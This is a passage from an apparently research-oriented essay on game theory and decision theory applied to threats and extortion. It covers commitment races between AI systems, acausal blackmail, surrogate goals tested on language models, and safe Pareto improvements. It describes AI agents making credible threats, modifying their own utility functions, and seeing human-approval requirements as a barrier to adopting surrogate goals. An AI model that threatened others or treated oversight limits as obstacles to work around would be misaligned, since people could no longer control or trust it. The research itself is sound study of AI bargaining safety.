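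Evidential reasoners have a further weakness, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with a case that involves no threat. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumor is true writes to her that exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be good news about her house. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. An evidential reasoner who had chosen a policy before the letter came would also refuse, since neither policy changes the chance of termites. The usual argument for acausal cooperation relies on evidential reasoning, which, as this case shows, someone can exploit by arranging the right correlations.

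### How many threateners respond to incentives

Alice doesn't need to be as certain as the blackmailer that her target will pay. She stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500, so she profits on average from threatening Bob only if he pays with a probability *p* above 1/3. More generally, if she demands *d* and carrying out the threat would cost her *c*, *p* must exceed *c*/(*c* + *d*).

Bob's best policy depends on whom he is likely to meet. Suppose a share *s* of potential threateners would threaten him whatever they expected him to do, and would carry out the threat if he refused. Another share *r* would threaten him only if they expected payment, and they know his policy. The rest never make threats. His average losses are:

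- If he always refuses: 10,000*s*
- If he always pays: 1,000(*s* + *r*)

Refusing is therefore better when *r* is greater than 9*s*. For example, if 5% of potential threateners are stubborn and 50% respond to incentives, refusing costs Bob $500 on average and paying costs him $550. If only 40% respond to incentives, paying costs him $450 and is better.

The 9 comes from the ratio of the harm to the demand. For a demand of $10, *r* would have to exceed 999*s*, so a policy of refusal is hardest to justify against small demands backed by threats of great harm. Repeated demands make refusal more attractive. If everyone who collected $1,000 from Bob came back once for another $1,000, refusing would be better whenever *r* exceeded 4*s*.

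Prediction errors have the same effect as stubbornness. Suppose every potential threatener wants to threaten only people who pay, but misjudges Bob's policy with probability *e*. Bob then loses 10,000*e* on average if his policy is to refuse, and 1,000(1 − *e*) if it is to pay. Refusing is better only if *e* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

### Objections to refusing

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but fallible predictor, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because although a disposition to refuse might have prevented the blackmail, the victim can no longer choose to prevent it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. The disagreement covers fewer cases than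 it may seem to, because an FDT agent would also pay unless the blackmailer was accurate enough. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent would refuse only if the blackmailer's error rate was below one in a million.

In a starker example from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, you must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Under FDT, you should take the left box even though you can see the bomb. The paper argues that this violates the basic principle that you should choose the best option when you know exactly what each one will give you.

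One reply from online discussion is that the bomb you see may not be real. If the predictor works by simulating you, you could be the simulation, and your choice would determine whether the real box contains a bomb. Similarly, a Bob facing a threat might exist only in Alice's simulation. This reply doesn't help if Alice predicts Bob without simulating anything that could wonder whether it is real.

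The critique also distinguishes evaluating acts from evaluating characters or dispositions. Bob could have an excellent disposition that sometimes leads him to a terrible act. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests accepting this and treating FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a rival to CDT and EDT. Both sides can agree that deterrence requires only that Bob has the disposition and that Alice knows about it.

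Schwarz points out that pride or a vengeful streak would deter blackmailers as well as FDT does. If Bob would get satisfaction worth more than $9,000 from defying Alice, refusing is his best response even after she has made the threat, so a causal decision theorist with his preferences would refuse. Schwarz concludes that whether FDT agents do better depends on their environment, what they care about and how one measures success. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They concede that they can't yet define fairness formally.

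A more practical difficulty is that Alice might not base her prediction on Bob's policy. In the critique's example, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. Similarly, if Alice threatens Bob because most people in his profession pay, his own refusal won't change her forecast. On the most natural reading of FDT, he should then treat the link between his choice and her forecast as a mere correlation and pay. Refusing protects him only if she would have predicted differently had he been someone who pays.

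### Giving in some of the time

Bob can give in just rarely enough that Alice gains nothing by threatening him, rather than always giving in or always refusing. In a published example based on the game of chicken, two drivers each get 0 if both swerve and −100 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. They can share the gains fairly by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average.

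Suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other always gives in, the aggressor gets 5. If the other swerves with probability 97%, the aggressor gets an average of

0.97 × 5 + 0.03 × (−100) = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 available from the coin toss. The aggressor would have done better to cooperate. The other driver gets −3.97, which is bad, but much better than the −100 that would follow from never giving in.

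Bob has to be stricter with Alice, because carrying out her threat costs her less relative to what she hopes to gain. He can pay with a probability of up to 1/3 without giving her a reason to threaten him. If he pays 30% of the time, she loses $50 on average by threatening him. This policy is better than always paying when *r* is greater than 6.3*s*. It is also better than flat refusal if it deters the same people, because stubborn threateners cost him an average of $7,300 each instead of $10,000.

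The less it costs Alice to harm Bob, the less often he can give in and still deter her. If pressing the button cost her $10, he could pay only about 1% of the time. If it cost her nothing, any chance of payment would make the threat profitable, so he would have to refuse every time. Even then, she would lose nothing by trying, so a slight doubt about his resolve would be enough to tempt her.

Randomizing also requires Bob to know a good deal about Alice's payoffs. If he thinks pressing the button costs her $500 but it costs only $100, a 30% chance of payment gives her an average profit of $230. Under the original proposal, a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should therefore always refuse. Alice must also be unable to predict the random draw, or she would make the threat only when Bob was going to pay.

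The same method can handle honest disagreements about fairness. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A responder who considers $5 fair can accept $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so she can't profit from exaggerating what she considers fair. But if she sincerely believes she deserves $6, they lose the $10 about one time in six. A commenter worried that such losses could become frequent in complicated situations, where ideas of fairness differ more. Responders could become more lenient after many failed deals, but that might give proposers a reason to exaggerate again.

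### Threateners can commit too

So far, Alice has adjusted her behavior to Bob's policy. She could instead commit to a policy and leave him to adjust. The table shows the problem for two agents who can each work out the other's policy. Alice's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob always refuses | Bob pays only if Alice threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens regardless** | $9,500, $0 | $11,000, $9,000 |
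| **Alice threatens only if she predicts payment** | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

These are the rival commitments that Baumann describes. Each agent wants to be the stubborn one, and if both are stubborn, Alice presses the button. If Bob takes Alice's policy as given, the flexible policy is never worse for him than flat refusal, but it rewards her for becoming stubborn.

Bob also can't rely on a better decision theory to protect him, since Alice could adopt the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents act as they would have precommitted to act. To illustrate the advantage, they describe a man dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she can tell that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. She leaves CDT and EDT agents to die because they wouldn't pay after arriving, but she rescues an FDT agent, who would. But the disposition that makes a promise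 credible can also make a threat credible. An updateless Alice presses the button after a refusal if a policy of doing so would have been profitable.

Changing one's preferences raises the same problem. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) notes that an artificial agent could publicly alter its utility function to make itself hate giving in to blackmail, or to make its own threats credible. The first change is hard to specify because an agent that will never give in to blackmail may still want to bribe some enemies to become allies.

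### Racing to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when both sides see the advantage of committing first. He argues that consequentialists, meaning agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options arose, are both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect these to work, and they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before the others.

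"Before" here refers to the order in which agents respond to each other, sometimes called logical time, rather than to clock time. In *The Commitment Races problem*, each agent has its own subjective timeline, on which it learns about others and makes choices. Suppose Alice fixed her policy a million years ago, after working out that someone like Bob would refuse. She committed earlier by the clock, but she was responding to him. If she had instead committed without considering how he would respond, and he had later worked out what she would do, he would have been responding to her. Agents who have never met can be ahead of or behind one another in this sense, and they can't tell which from when they committed by the clock.

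Agents in the race have an incentive to commit while they still know little. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial intelligences that each decide early on to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war. Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not prevent this, because the incentive to commit early applies before agents have had time to think it through and find a better commitment. He isn't certain that this will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on preventing it.

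An agent might try to avoid another agent's influence by not modeling it until after committing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally relied on this idea. In April 2025, its author withdrew that argument after finding a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating. Even if deliberate ignorance works for one agent, two agents who both use it can still make conflicting commitments.

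### Agents that behave like rocks

If a boulder rolls toward your car, you swerve. Refusing to swerve would be pointless, because the boulder would have come whatever your policy was. Alice may therefore want to resemble a boulder when she threatens Bob, either by making herself unable to respond to him or by sending someone who has no authority to negotiate.

Defenders of refusal answer that Bob should ask why the boulder is there. If it fell by itself, he should swerve. If someone pushed it, or made herself like one, because she expected people to swerve, he should treat it as a threat. Likewise, an employee without authority to negotiate is part of the employer's threat. The same reasoning led to the counterfactual test for telling threats from offers, but here it is applied one step earlier. In the game of splitting $10, a player who can only demand $9 would get it from a responder who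 accepts any positive amount, but would average less than $5 against one who accepts such a split slightly less than 5/9 of the time.

This answer depends on information that Bob may not have. He has to tell whether he faces a natural hazard or an agent that made itself inflexible, and whether an inflexible agent became so to extract payment or was always that way. If he can't, he again has to estimate how many of the obstacles he faces would be there whatever his policy was. If Alice did not base her commitment on any expectation about him, his refusal could not have prevented it.

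### Changing one's mind about a commitment

An updateless agent can commit too early because it hasn't thought of some possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study a game of chicken between a driver and a predictor that moves first but foresees her policy. The driver loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves while the predictor goes straight, and nothing if the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will go straight whatever it does, but a "crazy" one always goes straight.

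If the driver always goes straight, her average loss is ten times the probability that the predictor is crazy. If she swerves whenever the predictor goes straight, she loses 1. So she should swerve if she thinks the predictor is more than 10% likely to be crazy. Bob's condition gives the same 10% threshold when every potential threatener is either stubborn or responsive, because in both examples the harm is ten times the loss from giving in.

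Now suppose the driver has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to going straight, sees the predictor go straight too, and only then realizes that it may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps her commitment and may crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given this possibility at the start and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability, which means swerving if it is above 10%.

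But a normal predictor could foresee this and go straight just to make her think of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always both follow the best policy by her revised probabilities and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property. On that view, Bob would pay if he discovered that stubborn threateners were common enough, even though responsive threateners would then have a reason to bring that possibility to his attention.

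Agents can also make their commitments conditional on the other side's policy. If Alice yields to anyone who is sure to go straight, she gives Bob a reason to become stubborn. She could instead commit to giving him his best result only if he visibly does his part in an outcome she considers fair. He would then gain by becoming visibly cooperative. Randomized concession similarly makes cooperation slightly better for him than stubbornness. Both approaches require each agent to understand the other's policy, and neither guarantees that they will agree on what is fair. However, they can make a small disagreement much less harmful than the war in Kokotajlo's example.

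These methods make refusal less risky, but they don't ensure that targets commit before threateners do. Something else would have to favor refusal, such as cooperation among targets or punishment by third parties.

### Threats without communication

Now suppose Alice and Bob live so far apart that neither can affect or observe the other. Alice wants Bob to do something in his region that is worth $1,000 to her and would cost him $1,000. Her policy is to destroy something in her own region that is worth $10,000 to him if she predicts that he won't do it. Destroying it would cost her $500. Such a threat can influence Bob only if three conditions hold:

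- **Bob models Alice:** he works out that she probably exists, what she wants and what she would do if he refused.
- **Alice predicts Bob's response:** her forecast depends on what he decides after considering her threat.
- **Alice has a reason to carry out the threat:** she would inflict the harm even though it can no longer change his decision.

Bob needs evidence about Alice because he can just as easily imagine an agent who would punish him for doing what she wants. If he has no reason to think one more likely than the other, and they threaten equal harm, obeying either gains him nothing. This is a good reason to ignore a demand that one has merely thought up. It doesn't prove that all possible demands cancel exactly, and people who worry about acausal extortion often answer that some demands are more likely than others. But a small difference in likelihood would matter only if Bob could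 identify it, which would require knowing a great deal about distant agents. A more capable mind would be especially hard for him to model. He might find a simpler one easier if he knew anything about it, but he has no observations to start from.

Prediction is even more important here than in an ordinary threat, where Alice can see Bob pay before she decides whether to press the button. At a distance, she can rely only on her forecast of his choice. Suppose the probability that she exists and follows this policy is *π*, and her forecast matches his choice with probability *a*. Complying reduces his expected loss from the threat by 10,000*π*(2*a* − 1) dollars and costs him $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if *π*(2*a* − 1) exceeds 0.1. If her forecast is no better than a coin toss, complying does not reduce that loss. If her forecast is perfect but *π* is 1%, he spends $1,000 to avoid an expected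 loss of $100.

Alice would have to achieve this accuracy without observing Bob. She might reconstruct his reasoning in detail or rely on what agents like him usually do. In the second case, his own decision matters only as far as it is connected with theirs. The critique of FDT raises the deeper problem that there may be no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. Its example is two calculators that differ only in where they show a minus sign. They run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing on both, and the same algorithm if it has opposite meanings. If the critique is right, it may be unclear even in principle whether Alice's forecast depends on Bob's decision in the way FDT requires. An evidential reasoner needs only a correlation, but still has to estimate how strong it is.

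The calculation also shows that a low probability isn't always enough reason to dismiss a threat. If Alice threatened harm worth $10 billion to Bob, a far smaller *π* would make complying look worthwhile. An agent who always followed such calculations could be persuaded to comply by any story with high enough stakes. That is a reason to be suspicious of acting on them, especially when the probabilities are guesses, but it doesn't show that every such threat is empty.

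The requirement that Alice have a reason to carry out the threat is perhaps the most demanding of the three. By the time she would inflict the harm, which costs her $500, Bob has already made his decision, and he will never learn what she did. Her best outcome is for Bob to believe and comply with a threat she would not have carried out. If he can't tell an Alice who would follow through from one who wouldn't, he is equally likely to comply with either, so she gains nothing by following through.

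Alice would have a reason to follow through only if doing so made Bob more likely to comply. If he would almost never comply with a bluff, being the kind of agent who follows through would have to raise his probability of complying to about one in three to be worthwhile. This is a strong argument against expensive threats aimed at people, who can't examine a distant agent closely enough to tell whether it is bluffing. The argument is weaker when the harm costs Alice less. If it cost her $10, an increase of about one percentage point would be enough, and if it cost nothing, any increase would do. The argument also hardly applies to an agent who would enjoy the harm, though such an agent would not be making a threat in the sense used here.

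Someone who knows about acausal extortion but ignores such threats is as unprofitable a target as someone who has never heard of it. Some people worry that merely learning about it makes them vulnerable, because a threatener has no reason to target someone who has never thought of it, but knowing the general idea doesn't provide a model of any particular threatener. A person can reasonably decide to ignore such threats without first resolving the disputes about decision theory, since they haven't identified a threatener whose demands they could weigh against that policy.

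This reassurance depends on how little people know or can work out about distant agents, so it would not automatically apply to agents who could prove facts about one another's policies or accurately reconstruct one another's reasoning. Such agents could more easily tell real threats from bluffs. Resolving to refuse would not guarantee their safety, because a threatener might have committed to the threat without taking that resolution into account.

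## Redirecting threats so that carrying them out does less harm

Agents could try to reduce the harm done when threats are carried out, instead of forbidding threats. In Baumann's version of the button example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and spends $500 to ruin him if he refuses. If she responded to a refusal by destroying something Bob doesn't really care about, most of the waste would disappear, though she could still extort money from him. Under the conjecture, the waste is a common reason to adopt a no-threat norm, and that reason is weaker if agents can remove most of the waste without ending threats.

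A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adds to its existing ones so that threats will target the new goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines someone who fears death threats and comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody dies if the extortionist carries out the threat. People would find it hard to change their own goals like this, so Baumann thinks the method is more realistic for advanced AI systems.

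### A worthless token in place of the money

Suppose Bob owns a worthless token and lets an artificial agent manage his money. He has the agent treat the token's destruction exactly as it would treat the loss of his $10,000. Destroying the token would cost Alice $500, the same as pressing the button.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent pays** | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| **The agent refuses and Alice presses the button** | $9,500 | $0 |
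| **The agent refuses and Alice destroys the token** | $9,500 | $10,000 |

If the agent refuses 10% of the time and Alice always follows through, she can expect $10,850 whichever target she threatens. Bob can expect $8,100 if she threatens the money and $9,100 if she threatens the token, so switching to the token reduces the expected joint loss from $1,050 to $50. Bob would still be $900 better off with no threat than with the threat to the token.

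The method works only under three conditions:

- **Alice's willingness:** she is at least as willing to threaten the token as the money.
- **The agent's response:** it gives in to threats against the token as often as it would have given in to threats against the money.
- **Credibility:** Alice believes that the agent will respond this way.

If the agent gave in less often to threats against the token, Alice would go back to threatening the money. If it gave in more often, she would have more reason to make threats. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that leaves threats about as attractive as before. A surrogate that made threats less attractive could lead threateners to punish the target for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, because that is what the target cares about when deciding whether to adopt the surrogate.

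A surrogate can make threats more frequent even if the agent responds correctly. For example, an extortionist may prefer to threaten to make a platinum sphere because death threats are illegal. If the agent refuses 10% of the time, a threat against Bob's money costs him $1,900 on average, and a threat against the token costs him $900. The token would leave him worse off only if it made threats more than about 2.1 times as frequent. But if the agent refused only 1% of the time, an increase of more than about 10% would leave him worse off.

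### Keeping threats away from the money

If the agent responds identically to threats against the token and threats against the money, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening the token. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, suggest that the agent could give in less often to threats against the original goal. But a careless threatener might overlook the surrogate and make an ordinary threat, which the agent would then be too reluctant to give in to. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another solution, making threats against the surrogate slightly cheaper to carry out. Bob's agent could treat a threat against the token that would cost Alice $490 to carry out like a threat against the money that would cost her $500. She would save $10 whenever she carried out a threat, and her incentive to make threats would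 barely change.

Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a larger discount may be necessary if Alice knows something Bob doesn't. Suppose pressing the button costs her between $400 and $600, and only she knows the exact amount. If destroying the token costs $500, she still threatens the money whenever the button costs her less than that. She would direct all her threats at a token that cost just under $400 to destroy, but some of those threats would be more profitable than threatening the money. If the button cost her $600, threatening the money would be worthwhile only if the agent paid more than 37.5% of the time, while about 29% would be enough with the cheaper token.

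Alice could also threaten the original goal and the surrogate goal at once. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as caring about the size of the sphere, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. The surrogate must also be separate from the original goal. Someone who feared death and chose "prevent murder" as a surrogate would gain nothing, because one death threat would target both goals.

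### Making the change believable

Alice has reason to suspect that the agent is only pretending to care about the token. If she fell for such a pretence, she would threaten the token, and the agent would refuse without any harm to Bob. If she wrongly suspects a pretence, she threatens the money, and Bob is no worse off than he would have been without the token. Once the agent really cares about the token, it has a reason to keep this secret, because the news could attract threats, so it is easier to announce the change before making it.

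An agent would struggle to prove through its behavior that it now cares about the token. It could convince threateners by spending heavily to protect the token, but that would waste Bob's money. Ignoring the token until someone threatened it would avoid the waste, but the agent would then seem not to care. Baumann hopes that threateners will be able to inspect the goals of advanced AI systems directly.

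Yudkowsky objects that the new goals would be unstable. An agent that cared about the token could protect it with a second surrogate, or remove the goal so that nobody would threaten the token. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to care about keeping its new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of giving in to threats against the token if that policy was best for its original goals.

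Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. One method explained surrogate goals in the prompt. Another used three separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The third prompt therefore gave no sign that the real threat was harmless. Such a sign might have made the model less likely to give in. The three-prompt method and fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked about equally well, and both did much better than the single prompt. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The study measured how the models responded to threats, but it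 didn't test whether a threatener would trust them to respond that way.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes the idea to players who let representatives play a game for them. The players trust their representatives but can't predict what they will do, or even assign probabilities to it. The players look for new instructions that leave nobody worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

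Let Γ be the original game and Γ′ the game that the representatives play under the new instructions. Π(Γ) is the outcome they reach in Γ, and **u** gives the original players' payoffs. Then Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if, with certainty,

**u**(Π(Γ′)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)),

where the inequality holds for every player.

In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can raise an army or stay unarmed. If only one country is armed, it invades the other, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the victim −5. Raising an army is therefore better for each country whatever the other does. If both armed countries demand the desert, they go to war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to stay unarmed but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff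 first.

| | Armed countries | Unarmed, as the representatives score it | Unarmed, true payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands it** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands it** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action when another is better whatever the opponent does, and having such inferior actions available doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, the new instructions change the result only when the representatives would have gone to war, and each country then gets 1 instead of −3.

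Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could raise an army and invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if players submit programs that can read each other, they can reach any safe Pareto improvement (SPI) in a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the default play gives each player at least the lowest payoff an opponent could force on her.

Not every game has an SPI of this kind, but extra commitments make SPIs more common. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, allow players to pay each other. In their version of chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and the best result either driver can expect in ordinary play is 5. The drivers can use payments and an otherwise unused option to move every payoff halfway toward 5, so a crash gives each −2. They face the same strategic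 choice as before, but every outcome is at least as good for both. If players can also trade with outsiders, an SPI exists in nearly every game where the players' total payoff is not fixed. Distant agents who can't pay anyone could not use these extensions.

### Why players might agree to take part

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves nobody worse off than the strategies the players apply it to, but a player may still refuse to take part if she expects that taking part will make others bargain harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for players who have probabilistic beliefs about one another's programs. Each program has a default strategy, and if the two defaults would lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs can renegotiate and switch to a better one that both accept.

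For example, suppose two people want to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot has the reverse payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each program accepts only its owner's favorite slot, both people get nothing. If both programs also accept the third slot as a fallback, each person gets 1.

The players might disagree about which improvement to accept, so each program can list a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other program. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate far enough that everyone gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for them. For example, if the only possible payment is up to $1,000 from Bob to Alice, the efficient outcomes range from $10,000 each to $11,000 for Alice and $9,000 for Bob. Alice is therefore guaranteed $10,000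 and Bob $9,000. If Bob refused to pay, they might end up with exactly these amounts because he destroyed $1,000 of his own money and Alice left the button alone.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Programs:** they can read each other exactly, and the players choose them independently.
- **No punishment for renegotiating:** each player is certain that a program that doesn't renegotiate with hers will treat it no worse than it would treat her default.
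- **No punishment for fallbacks:** each player is certain that others won't withdraw outcomes she prefers because she has added a fallback that is no better for them than the result they would otherwise get or their guaranteed minimum.
- **Ties:** players who expect the same payoff either way choose to renegotiate and to accept more outcomes.
- **Selection:** the rule for choosing among acceptable outcomes never makes anyone worse off when the programs add outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the current choice.

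The assumptions about punishment have some support. Bob's fallback is no better for him than paying in full, so Alice can offer it without giving him a reason to refuse.

### Bargaining harder with a safety net

The fallback could still change how Alice and Bob bargain. Without it, Alice's threat is profitable only if Bob pays more than a third of the time. With it, a refusal leaves her with $10,000, so any chance of payment makes the threat profitable. Bob would also lose no more by refusing than by paying. The token causes less of a problem because Alice still has to spend $500 to destroy it.

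A player would agree to a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) only if it didn't encourage the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, where protection against a loss makes people take more risks. One possible test is whether an agent makes the same demands as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part. A stricter test is whether it makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part. For example, an agent that demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart would stay out. The researchers have not settled which test players would need.

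Oesterheld has raised the related problem that, even if the token improves on Bob's default strategy, Bob could consider another, such as refusing every threat. One answer is that he should adopt the surrogate goal before making any other commitments. His agent then cares about the token when it decides how to respond to threats, so it has something to lose from being stubborn. If Bob decided first, knowing that later threats would only affect a worthless token, he could be reckless without risking anything he values.

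The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda lists further weaknesses in the argument for taking part. Agents may judge one another by crude features, such as whether they use SPIs at all, and bargain harder against those that do. The algorithm behind the guarantee also offers its fallback too readily, which makes it exploitable, though this seems easy to fix. Unpublished work suggests that players may not need to commit simultaneously, but the researchers still have to check this.

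They expect that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs, but worry that early systems or their developers could rule out SPIs by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The center plans to test current models for commitments and reasoning that would rule out SPIs. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts involved, even when given substantial context.

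### Surrogates for agents without contact

SPIs may suit agents with different values because the agents don't have to agree on a fair division first. But distant agents can't tell one another which surrogates they have chosen. For a surrogate to protect Bob, Alice would have to predict which harmless event in her own region he would treat as a serious loss. Almost any event could serve, so Baumann suggests that agents who can't communicate may need a Schelling point to choose the same or similar surrogates.

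Choosing a surrogate goal is harder when agents share values. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives also want her to live, but each family member adopts a different surrogate. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate puts pressure on only one person, so an extortionist may still prefer the death threat. Similarly, a threat to cause suffering could influence every distant agent who cares about suffering. To deflect it, those agents would need surrogates that overlap as much as their original goals do. Baumann sees no clear way to coordinate on such a scheme, and some agents might have a reason to depart from it, for instance because a rarer surrogate might attract fewer threats.

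## When correlated choices favour making no threats

Targets can refuse threats or adopt surrogate goals, but correlated choices could also give a threatener a reason to hold back, since her restraint is evidence that similar agents hold back too. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) therefore favours abstaining when the threats she can expect to avoid this way would harm her more than making threats would benefit her. How often that is true depends on who else exists, how strongly their choices correlate with hers and how much they could hurt her.

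### Treutlein's model

In Treutlein's model of ECL, a large number *n* of players live in separate regions. Each player has a type, which describes her values and her situation. She knows her own type but not the others'. All players start with the same prior probabilities over types, and each then updates on her own type. Let *p*(*t*′ | *t*) be the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any other player having type *t*′.

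The model makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is additive separability, which means a player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the players in each region. This holds for an agent who wants to maximize total happiness, but not for one who cares about average happiness across the universe, because then the value of adding a happy person depends on how happy everyone else is. The second is that beliefs, payoffs and strategies depend only on types, so players of the same type act alike.

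Let *u*(*t*′, *t*) be what a player of type *t*′ contributes to the values of type *t*. The expected utility of a player of type *t* is then

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) *u*(*t*′, *t*).

The first term is what she does for her own values in her own region. The sum covers every type, including hers, and weights each type's contribution by how common she thinks that type is.

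Now suppose that everyone switches from a default to a compromise, which changes each *u*(*t*′, *t*) by Δ(*t*′, *t*). When *n* is large, what one player does in her own region hardly matters, so a player of type *t* gains if

Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) Δ(*t*′, *t*) > −*p*(*t* | *t*) Δ(*t*, *t*),

where the sum now covers only the other types. The left side is what her values gain when players of other types compromise. The right side is what they lose because players of her own type compromise as well. (Treutlein's summary prints the difference on the left with its sign reversed, but his Corollary 40 has it the right way round.) If she is certain that everyone shares her type, the left side is zero and she has nobody to trade with.

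### What a threatener would give up

The calculations below illustrate this condition using Baumann's version of the button example. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob, and she can spend $500 to destroy his $10,000. If one threat in five ends in harm and the rest end in payment, a threat earns Alice $700 on average and costs Bob $2,800. A threat's payoffs depend on the target's response as well as the threatener's choice, so they fit an additively separable model only if we hold the targets' behavior fixed.

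Suppose agents with Alice's values and agents with Bob's values live throughout the universe, and each can make one such threat against something the other group values. Let *s* be Alice's probability that any other agent has Bob's values. If everyone gave up threats, her values would gain an average of 2,800*s* dollars per agent and lose 700(1 − *s*) dollars. The gain exceeds the loss if *s* is above 20%.

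This assumes that everyone adopts the same policy. To allow for weaker correlations, let π be the chance that an agent is in a position to make a threat, and τ the chance that someone else is in a position to make one against her. Suppose her own abstention raises the probability that others abstain by ρ. A policy of abstaining costs her 700π dollars on average and saves her 2,800ρτ dollars, so she should abstain if

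ρτ/π > 1/4.

For an agent who is equally likely to be a threatener or a target, making no threats is the better choice only if ρ is more than 25 percentage points. If she is three times as likely to be the threatener, ρ must be more than 75 points. If she is more than four times as likely, even a perfect correlation isn't enough.

The threshold also depends on how many threats end in harm:

| Threats that end in harm | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss | ρτ/π must exceed |
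|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1 |
| 10% | $850 | $1,900 | 0.45 |
| 20% | $700 | $2,800 | 0.25 |
| 50% | $250 | $5,500 | 0.045 |

If every target pays, threats only transfer money, and an agent with equal exposure gains nothing by abstaining, however strong the correlation. An imperfect correlation can be enough to favour abstaining only because some threats destroy value. This supports one part of the conjecture, since agents have more reason to give up threats when the threats are more wasteful. It also means that threateners have more reason to abstain when targets refuse more often. Once more than two thirds of threats end in harm, making them is unprofitable even if the threateners' choices are unrelated.

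### How strong the correlation has to be

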